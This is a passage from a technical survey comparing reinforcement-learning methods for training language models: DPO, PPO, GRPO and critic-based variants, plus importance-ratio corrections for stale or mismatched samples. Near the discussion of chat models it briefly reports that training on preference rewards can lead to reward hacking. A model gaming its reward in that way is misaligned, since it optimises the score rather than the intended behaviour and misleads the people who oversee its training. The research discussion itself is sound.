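In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO was also far easier to run, and developers of open models soon adopted it for Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct.

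Huang and colleagues compared DPO, which merges the reward model with the policy, to an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons in the same order. DPO's implied scores predicted held-out human choices less accurately at all three model sizes. The researchers suggest this is partly because a reward model can change its score through a single added layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens.

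### Responses outside the comparisons

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) defended PPO. They proved that any policy optimal for PPO with a fitted reward model also minimizes DPO's loss, but that the reverse is false. Suppose the only comparison prefers "Hello" to "Hi", and the reference model gives each 50% and never writes gibberish. DPO's loss depends only on how likely "Hi" is relative to "Hello", so it is minimized whenever "Hi" has a probability of zero. A policy that writes "Hello" 10% of the time and gibberish 90% of the time therefore minimizes DPO's loss. It is not optimal for PPO, because its KL penalty would be infinite.

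Real language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows what DPO's loss permits rather than what usually happens. But in a small simulation, DPO raised the probability of a response outside the data from 11% to 23%.

A larger experiment used Llama 2 with seven billion weights and a dataset of comparisons about safety and helpfulness. One starting model had learned only from general instructions, and the other had also learned from the dataset's safe responses. Separate models, which played no part in training, scored the results:

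| Starting model | Further training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | none | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| General | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| General | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| General and safe responses | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| General and safe responses | DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| General and safe responses | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

DPO improved when the starting model was closer to the data. In the four-round version, the current model generated new responses and a reward model labeled them before each round. This version matched PPO in safety but remained less helpful.

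On Anthropic's dialogues, PPO beat DPO by a small margin. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's better on 30, a difference that could be due to chance. Human raters favoured PPO by 45 to 29.

PPO's clearest wins came in programming, where the reward was verifiable: 10 points if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. These results therefore say little about chat models with learned rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems that Code Llama, with 34 billion weights, solved in five attempts on APPS, and in ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples on CodeContests:

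| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

With seven billion weights, however, PPO did slightly worse on APPS than supervised fine-tuning.

The gains also depended on tuning. With 64 responses per batch, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the rate of the model it started from. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. On the dialogues, the same three changes moved the average score only from 0.706 to 0.718. A researcher who tried PPO on code with default settings could reasonably have concluded that it did not work. Xu and colleagues also set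 λ to 1, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues had found best, although the two papers disagree about PPO.

### The same data for both methods

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the most careful comparison. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, started from Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, and trained it with both methods on the same five sets of comparisons. Four of the sets had 60,908 comparisons, and Chatbot Arena's had 20,465. The scores are averages over six kinds of skill, measured by 11 benchmarks, and the starting model scored 56.8:

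| Comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: choices by visitors to a website | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange: votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's dialogues: paid raters | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar: synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback: synthetic, with several qualities scored separately | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO won on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It gained 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but lost 2.5 on truthfulness. With a newer base model, Llama 3, PPO scored 64.9 and DPO 64.1. (A sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but its figures favour PPO.)

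PPO needed much more compute than DPO for this small lead. It took three days on 256 Google TPU chips, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours on either 128 or 256 chips. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's time. Collecting 512 responses at once instead of 64 cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy then learned from slightly outdated responses, and its average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. That drop is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, which suggests that the lead depends on fresh samples. The evidence is weak, though, because two reported runs with the standard setup also differed by half a point (61.7 and 62.2).

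Better reward models helped less than expected. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a broader mix of comparisons raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse. The choice of prompts mattered when the goal was narrow. With the larger reward model and prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set, PPO raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to a general mix did not raise the overall average.

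### Data first, then fresh samples

The preference data mattered most. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, switching from the worst preference dataset to the best added 6.3 points with either method, while switching from DPO to PPO added at most 1.2. The reward model mattered second most for specific skills such as mathematics, and one that is too weak can ruin a training run, as happened with the smallest Pythia models.

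The evidence for sampling during training is stronger than the evidence for PPO's clipping and critic. DPO became much safer when it learned from new responses, and REINFORCE and RLOO did well with fresh samples but without clipping or a critic. None of these studies compared RLOO with a well-tuned PPO given the same number of responses, so it is unclear whether PPO adds anything beyond the sampling. The programming results are the best evidence that it might, but on APPS iterative DPO had only five sampled programs per problem, all from the starting model.

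These results are from 2023 and 2024 and cover models of at most 34 billion parameters, and much of the judging was done by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Since then, major open recipes have mostly used DPO to train on fixed sets of comparisons, and GRPO or variants such as DAPO and GSPO to train on samples newly generated by the model.

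## Whether PPO needs its value function (2024 to 2026)

RLOO had shown that the rewards of other responses to the same prompt can replace a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the same idea and became the most widely used alternative to PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO and gave two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the reward at every token while the reward model normally scores only the last one.

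### GRPO with a group of four responses

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem, and a program gives a response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses to the prompt from the old policy. Here there are four, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.
2. Compute the mean of the rewards, 0.5, and their standard deviation, also 0.5.
3. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. The four advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
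4. Give every token in a response that response's advantage, and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

For token t of response i, the advantage is

Â_{i,t} = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so all tokens in a response share one advantage. Suppose the first response contains 200 tokens of a wrong approach, followed by a correction and the right solution. GRPO reinforces the wrong approach as strongly as the correction. Over many samples such errors tend to cancel, because useful steps appear more often in correct responses, so the shared advantage adds noise rather than systematic error. An accurate critic would reduce that noise by giving the mistake and the correction different advantages.

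If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. The variant Dr. GRPO skips this division, so the advantages are 0.75 and −0.25.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. For each token, the loss includes β times

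π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

which is never negative, unlike a single log-ratio. The penalty then has no effect on the advantages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO's version adds up over the tokens of a response and may therefore discourage long ones.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the retreat from critics

DeepSeek first used GRPO with a learned reward model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO as part of general post-training and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences. GRPO became popular later, through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

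An experimental version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and the rewards came from automatic checks of answers and format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, and others tried to reproduce the result. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists GRPO for most of the competitive open replications in its table. As Lambert points out, dropping the critic left these projects with one less large network to hold in memory.

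DeepSeek's evidence against the critic was modest. In a test on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open code, but came close to it at λ = 1. DeepSeek concluded that PPO could compete but took more tuning and computation. It also argued that a critic is poorly suited to long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial response.

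### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Researchers at ByteDance tried to repair PPO after its default settings failed. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on competition mathematics. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) With ordinary PPO, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The automatic check gave no extra reward for brevity, so the team looked for the cause in the advantages and found two problems with the critic.

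The critic started as a copy of a reward model, as in InstructGPT. Reward models tend to give low scores to unfinished responses, so the critic predicts more reward as a response goes on, even if the chance of success has not changed. Suppose the prediction rises by 0.001 at every token. With λ = 0.95, GAE adds up these increases to an advantage of about 0.02 for a token far from the end, but only 0.008 for a token ten places from the end. Because early tokens get higher advantages than late ones, the policy learns to write shorter responses.

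The other problem lasts throughout training. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the advantages of early tokens. In many implementations, the critic's training target uses the same λ, so the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's own later predictions, and errors in them persist.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. Before training the policy, they froze it, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the rewards that these responses actually earned. They also separated the two uses of λ, setting it to 1 for the critic's targets and keeping it below 1 for the policy's advantages. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems, with up to about 8,000 tokens of context:

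| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ values | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

With twice the context, the repaired PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. PPO's advantage did not extend to other subjects. On graduate-level science questions, GRPO scored 49.4% and PPO 48.8%.

Setting λ to 1 for the policy as well gave only 29.4%, compared with 41.9% at 0.99. But Ahmadian and colleagues had found λ = 1 best for chat models, and DeepSeek had found it much better than 0.95. These results probably differ because of the quality of the critic, since relying on its predictions helps once it has learned to predict well but hurts before then.

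### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, addressed this in *VAPO* (2025), which sets λ separately for each response of length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

This makes GAE's reach, about 1/(1 − λ) tokens, a fixed multiple α of the response's length. The final reward's weight in the first token's advantage is then about e^(−1/α), regardless of length.

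Yue and colleagues set α to 0.05. Two methods from 2026 use the same formula with larger values. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, use 0.4 in their main study of the setting, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use 1.5. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the choices compare as follows:

| Setting | Tokens GAE looks ahead | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
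|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 20 | practically 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 500 | 0.000000002 |
| α = 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| α = 1.5 | 15,000 | 0.51 |

VAPO's early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic, while the later methods depend on it much less. This fits VAPO's ablations on AIME 2024, where the full method scored 60, compared with 11 without critic pretraining, 33 without separate λ values and 45 without the length-adaptive λ. Plain PPO scored 5. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO and the best earlier method without a critic, scored 50, so using a critic improved on it only with all three repairs. VAPO also kept group sampling, with 16 responses per prompt, and scored five points lower without it. It therefore had the overhead of both a critic and group sampling.

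### One response per prompt

An accurate critic should remove the need to sample a group of responses for each prompt. Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO) samples only one. To design it, its developers looked for causes of unstable training using 1,460 problems that a small model could already solve, on which a sound method should reach nearly full reward. PPO's ratio clipping failed this test, so they replaced it with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. They also made two changes involving the critic and its output.

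An ordinary critic can predict impossible values, such as 1.7 when the reward is always between 0 and 1. BPCO squeezes the network's raw output z into the range of possible rewards:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π)

BPCO also does not normalize the advantages in each batch. When a policy has almost mastered its task, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise. Dividing them by their standard deviation turns +0.01 and −0.01 into +1 and −1, so the policy keeps making large updates. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that normalization greatly helped PPO on programming problems, but their policy was far from mastering them, so the two findings may not conflict.

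With the same total number of responses, BPCO did better than Dr. GRPO on mathematics for two of three models and about equally well for the third. These comparisons leave out the computing time and memory that the critic needs.

Hou and colleagues train agents that write code or call tools over many turns, and some attempts take far longer than others. GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in a group, and by then the policy has changed and the other responses are out of date. Their method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), therefore drops groups and trains on each response as soon as it is finished. It updates the critic twice for each policy update and freezes the critic's attention layers, where most of the instability arose. It also skips the text that tools return when it computes advantages, since the policy did not write it.

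The fairest comparison gives GRPO the same protection against outdated samples:

| Test | GRPO (%) | SAO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME, harder mathematics | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Replacing the critic with the average of a prompt's last eight rewards lowered the AIME score to 79.8%. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion weights.

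Models can also learn from single responses without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses neither a critic nor a group, and instead subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. With a limit on how far whole responses may drift and a change in how the loss weights long ones, training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a small model and 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter model. This stability does not show that the method beats a good critic, but it weakens the argument that training on single responses requires one.

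### More than 1,200 runs at different batch sizes

VAPO and SAO each compared methods at a single batch size, meaning the number of responses per policy update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, suspected that the batch size determines which method wins. The team, from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, carried out more than 1,200 training runs. Of these, 96 used language models, and most of the rest used small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

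For mathematics, they trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on single answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For terminal tasks, a model with four billion weights typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked the result. Both rewards were verifiable. PPO used the length-adaptive λ with different values of α, where a small α means heavy reliance on the critic. The table gives average test scores:

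| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
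| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 and 1.9 points at the two smallest batch sizes, 4 and 16. In terminal tasks, it led by up to 5.9 points. At the largest batch sizes, the lead disappeared, and PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO. Batches of 4 and 16 are far smaller than normal, and they left GRPO with only two and four responses per group. The leads of about one point at batch sizes of 64 and 256 are more relevant to mathematics training in practice.

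### Bias, variance and the crossover

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by asking how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. They measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the alignment, the cosine that the method would reach with unlimited samples, and ν is the noise scale. A larger batch reduces the effect of ν but cannot raise the cosine above c. A critic lowers ν, because its predictions remove some of the noise, but its errors also lower c. If PPO has both the lower noise and the lower alignment, and leads at small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

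B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000, and PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200. At a batch size of 100, the expected cosine is 0.30 for GRPO and 0.46 for PPO. The cosines are equal at a batch size of about 1,200, and at 10,000 GRPO's is higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.79 for PPO. If PPO relied less on its critic and had an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 600, the cosines would be equal at a batch size of about 3,100 instead.

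Longer tasks make GRPO noisier because one reward covers more actions. In a task with a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. With 200 actions and light reliance on the critic, PPO still led at the largest batch tested, 65,536. The formula predicted the measured cosines well in the control tasks, but one of its premises, that PPO has the lower noise scale, held in only 66 of 90 comparisons there. The team did not measure alignment and noise scale in this way for the language models, so the explanation for those results is an extrapolation from the control tasks.

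### The price of a critic

On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 scored about the same as GRPO with a batch of 512 (33.8 and 32.9 points) but used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, against 342 for GRPO. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all PPO runs shared. A single PPO run with its own pretraining would therefore need about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. With a batch of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

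Several features of the study limit how far these numbers reach:

- Both methods used the same masked objective, which ignores any token whose importance ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5, instead of PPO's clipping. The study compares two ways of computing advantages, not the two algorithms as published.
- Each terminal result comes from one training seed. The reported errors cover repeated evaluations of the same policy, not differences between training runs.
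- The critics saw information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the grading tests. In mathematics, removing it changed accuracy by less than a point. The team reports no such check for terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.
- The number of updates and the policy's learning rate stayed the same at every batch size.

The fixed learning rate most affects the GPU-hour comparison. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, doubled GRPO's batch without changing the learning rate and needed 67% more samples to reach the same score. Raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size removed most of this penalty over a wide range. GRPO with a batch of 512 might therefore have needed fewer than 342 GPU-hours with a better learning rate. The scores at equal batch sizes are safer evidence, and they favour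 the critic when responses are long and there are few samples.

### Chat models and learned rewards

None of these comparisons involved a chat model trained with a reward model built from human preferences. The closest is a test of BPCO in which a language model graded open-ended answers against written rubrics. BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually reached a similar score. Showing the rubric to the critic made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

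The argument about length probably applies to chat too, because a chat response usually has hundreds of tokens and one turn, which makes it more like the mathematics tasks than the terminal tasks. If so, a critic would add little at batches of about a thousand responses, and perhaps a point at smaller batches. Short responses would also make both of the faults that caused PPO to collapse less severe, which may be why developers could initialize critics from reward models for years without noticing either fault.

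A reward model's scores can include a different arbitrary constant for each prompt. GRPO subtracts this constant exactly, whereas a critic has to learn it for every prompt. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar argument for GRPO. BPCO's bounded critic also needs a known range of rewards, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not provide, so a developer would first have to clip or rescale the scores.

GRPO's weak point is that it divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences in score. Four answers with scores of 1.50, 1.51, 1.49 and 1.50 are nearly equal, but GRPO gives the second an advantage of +1.41 and the third −1.41. With a learned reward, such small gaps may be only error. The mathematics results do not reveal this problem because verifiable rewards of 0 and 1 cannot differ by such small amounts. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by omitting the division.

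Neither keeping nor dropping the value function protects against a faulty reward model. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which has no value function, and still found that too many steps with preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. It therefore added those rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. A good value function might even speed up reward hacking, since it would identify more precisely which tokens raise the score.

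The best argument for a critic in chat training is that real users normally see and rate only one response. Hou and colleagues simulated this feedback with a judge that rewarded one writing style at a time and switched styles twice. SAO adapted quickly after each switch, while a policy whose baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards adapted more slowly and ended lower. However, the judge was a language model with a simple rule, and Hou and colleagues caution that their findings may not transfer to RLHF outside agent tasks.

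## Importance ratios when the sampling and training models differ (2022 to 2026)

Schulman and colleagues gave PPO an importance ratio in 2017 so that a policy could take several gradient steps on a batch it had just written. At the first step the ratio was 1, because the model that wrote the text and the model in training were identical. In large training systems they now rarely are. If μ is the sampling policy, the model that actually generated the text, the ratio for a token is

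ρ_t = π_θ(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t)

and it can differ from 1 before any training on the batch has begun.

John Schulman, PPO's first author, remarked in June 2026 that the ratio had proved useful against numerical error, asynchronous training and noise in the forward pass (the computation that turns text into token probabilities). None of these uses was foreseen in the 2017 paper. In principle the ratio corrects for all three problems, but the exact correction is too noisy for long responses, so developers use approximations, which introduce their own errors.

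### Three causes of a ratio other than 1

The sampling and training models originally differed because PPO makes several updates from each batch. InstructGPT split each batch into eight minibatches, so the policy had already changed seven times by the last one.

The sampling and training models can also differ because the sampling model's weights are stale. Generating text is slow, and one answer can take far longer than the rest of its batch, as Lambert points out, so a system that waits for every answer leaves many processors idle. An asynchronous system keeps generating with an older copy of the policy while the trainer updates the current one. Some systems even load new weights in the middle of a response, so its tokens come from several versions of the policy.

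The remaining cause is training-inference mismatch, which occurs even when the weights are the same. Developers use separate software for generating text and for training because training software generates text much more slowly. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that vLLM, a text-generation program, was 12 times as fast as a popular training library at generating short responses with a seven-billion-parameter model. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each addition. In a four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Training uses finer formats, so the errors are smaller, but every token requires a vast number of additions. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny difference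 can also change which subnetworks process the token.

The three effects multiply. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 20%, and the training software computes 21% from the same weights. By the time the trainer reaches the batch, newer weights give 23%, and after several minibatches 25%. The ratio is then

ρ_t = (21/20) · (23/21) · (25/23) = 1.05 × 1.095 × 1.087 = 1.25

PPO's usual clipping limit of 1.2 would zero this token's gradient if its advantage were positive, even though the updates on the current batch raised its probability by less than 9%.

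Developers could remove each of these causes, but each fix has a drawback. They could take one training step per batch, let processors sit idle, or make the two programs compute identical results. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, judge a complete match impractical because it takes extensive engineering and slows generation.

### Staleness with a learned reward model

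Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the most direct test of how stale samples can be before chat training suffers. They used OpenAI's Reddit summaries, a 410-million-parameter policy, and a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The policy generated N minibatches of 512 responses before any update, then took one gradient step on each minibatch. With N = 1 every sample comes from the current policy, and with N = 64 the last minibatch comes from a policy 63 steps old.

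PPO did best of the tested algorithms on fresh samples and almost as well with N = 2, but its win rate against human-written summaries fell as N grew. Staleness slowed PPO, but at a given distance from the starting model, fresh and stale runs had about the same win rate. RLOO also lost much of its performance, even when modified for stale samples.

Online DPO was the most robust to stale samples. It samples two responses, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and applies DPO's loss to the pair. With N = 64, it was the only algorithm that still learned a reasonable amount. Having two responses per prompt probably doesn't explain its robustness, because supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses also deteriorated with stale samples. Larger policies tolerated more staleness, but larger reward models did not help.

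The team then built a truly asynchronous system, in which the trainer always learned from responses one step old, and used it to train a chatbot based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with online DPO. According to GPT-4o, the chatbot's answers beat human-written ones 57.2% of the time with either synchronous or asynchronous training, and asynchronous training took 38% less time. On school mathematics with a verifiable reward, accuracy was 52.2% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous training, and training time fell from 218 to 129 minutes. On summarization, the largest policy trained 25% faster at equal quality, but this exaggerates the gain because the synchronous system generated text with the slow training library. The chatbot comparison is a better guide to the gain because both systems used vLLM.

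These asynchronous runs did not include PPO. The case for running PPO one step behind rests on the small difference between N = 1 and N = 2 in a small model writing short summaries. Developers have nonetheless adopted the one-step design, including for the open recipe Tülu 3. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) also covers preference tuning, but it replaces the policy gradient with an objective designed for off-policy samples, so its results provide little evidence about PPO's ratio.

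### Why exact correction fails

The exact correction for a complete response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens:

w(y) = π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x) = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T

If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the sampling policy, the response gets a weight of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. In a batch with one response of each kind, almost all of the update would come from the first, regardless of how good either response was.

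PPO uses the ratio of each token separately, which avoids the product but estimates something else. Han and Hu set out the difference:

| | Whole-sequence ratio | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates without bias | the gradient of the true average reward | the gradient of PPO's surrogate objective |
| What it corrects | the whole response | the choice of one token, with the text before and after it still drawn from μ |
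| Variance | can explode as responses get longer | much lower, though rare tokens can still have large ratios |

To see the bias, suppose a two-token response earns 1 if both tokens are right and 0 otherwise. If the sampling policy gets each token right 50% of the time, its average reward is 0.25. If the current policy gets each right 60% of the time, its true average is 0.36, but the estimate from token ratios is 0.35, because it adds 0.05 for each token's improvement separately. If the current policy gets each right 90% of the time, the true average is 0.81 and the estimate is 0.65. The bias is therefore harmless while the two policies are close but becomes serious as they diverge.

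Token ratios have another weakness when the training and generation software compute different probabilities. The surrogate objective guarantees improvement only over the sampling policy. Suppose the policy's average reward is 0.60 with the training software's probabilities but 0.55 with the generation software's. An update that reaches 0.58 improves on the sampling policy but makes the trained policy worse. Han and Hu see no way to fix this through the weighting, so they suggest reducing the mismatch.

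### Decoupled PPO

PPO's old policy has two jobs. It is the denominator of the ratio, which corrects for who wrote the text, and it is also the centre of the band that limits each update. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, gave the jobs to separate models. The correction has to use the sampling policy μ, but the limit can use any recent policy, π_prox:

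L = E_μ[(π_prox / μ) · min(ρ′ A, clip(ρ′, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)], with ρ′ = π_θ / π_prox

In the earlier example, let π_prox be the policy at the start of the update round, which gave the token a probability of 23%. Then ρ′ is 25/23, or 1.087, which is inside the band, so the token keeps its gradient. Multiplying ρ′ by the factor in front, 23/20, gives the full correction of 1.25.

Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by holding data back for a fixed number of rounds before training on it. Ordinary PPO got worse with even slightly stale data, whichever of the two policies it used as the old policy. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds old, which is more than 500,000 game steps. But with very stale data, centring the band on the sampling policy made training more stable, a finding that became relevant again when others applied the idea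 to language models.

### Capping and discarding ratios

Most practical repairs keep the token ratio and limit its extremes. The table shows how much weight four rules give a token with a positive advantage:

| Rule | Typical limits | Weight if ρ = 1.3 | Weight if ρ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | none | 1.3 | 8 |
| Truncation: min(ρ, C) | C = 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Masking: ρ inside a range, otherwise 0 | 0.5 to 5 | 1.3 | 0 |
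| PPO's clipping | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

IcePop, which the Ling team published in 2025, uses the masking rule to handle disagreement between the two programs and adds PPO's clipping for changes between versions of the policy. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax in the same year, uses truncation. Its update for a token is

min(ρ_t, C) · A_t · ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

with the weight held constant, so every token keeps some gradient. The motive was that PPO's clipping tends to silence tokens that start out improbable but matter for reasoning. Qi and colleagues later listed the tokens that clipping blocked most often in mathematics training, and found many numbers and symbols, along with words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus".

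GSPO, also from 2025, gives a whole response one ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

ρ_seq = [π_θ(y | x) / μ(y | x)]^(1/T)

If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely than before, the geometric mean of the token ratios is 1.01, while their product, the exact weight, is about 21,000. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to the whole response, with a clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the published settings. That range lets the exact weight vary from about 0.74 to 1.49 for 1,000 tokens, but from about 0.05 to 55 for 10,000, so the rule allows larger changes in probability for longer responses. The geometric mean also introduces bias, and being unbiased is the one advantage of the exact weight.

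Independent tests have found limits to all these rules. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, using samples up to 12 steps old. Training collapsed with truncation, masking and GSPO. Among the capping and masking rules compared, truncating the whole-sequence ratio at 8 delayed the collapse longest.

### Watching the effective sample size

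Huang and colleagues traced the collapse to batches in which a few responses carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 8, 1, 1 and 1, it is 121/67, or about 1.8. In runs that failed, the effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one jumped, and accuracy dropped. The effective sample size can serve as a warning signal that takes little compute, since it is calculated from the weights alone.

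Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), takes smaller steps when the batch is less informative. If B is the number of responses in the batch, the learning rate η becomes

η_eff = η · √[(ESS/B) / (ESS/B when the samples are fresh)]

If the effective share of the batch is normally 90% and falls to 22.5%, the learning rate halves. VCPO also chooses the baseline that minimizes the variance of the weighted gradient:

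b = Σ_i w_i² ‖g_i‖² R_i / Σ_i w_i² ‖g_i‖²

where g_i is the gradient of the log-probability of response i. Responses with large weights and large gradients contribute most of the noise, so they count most in the baseline. This replaces the plain average of a group and needs no critic, though it made each training step 19% slower.

| Test | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours |
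|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle (10 steps stale) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 | 90 |
| MATH-500 (10 steps stale) | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 | 93 |
| AIME 2025 with tools (2 steps stale) | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 | 169 |

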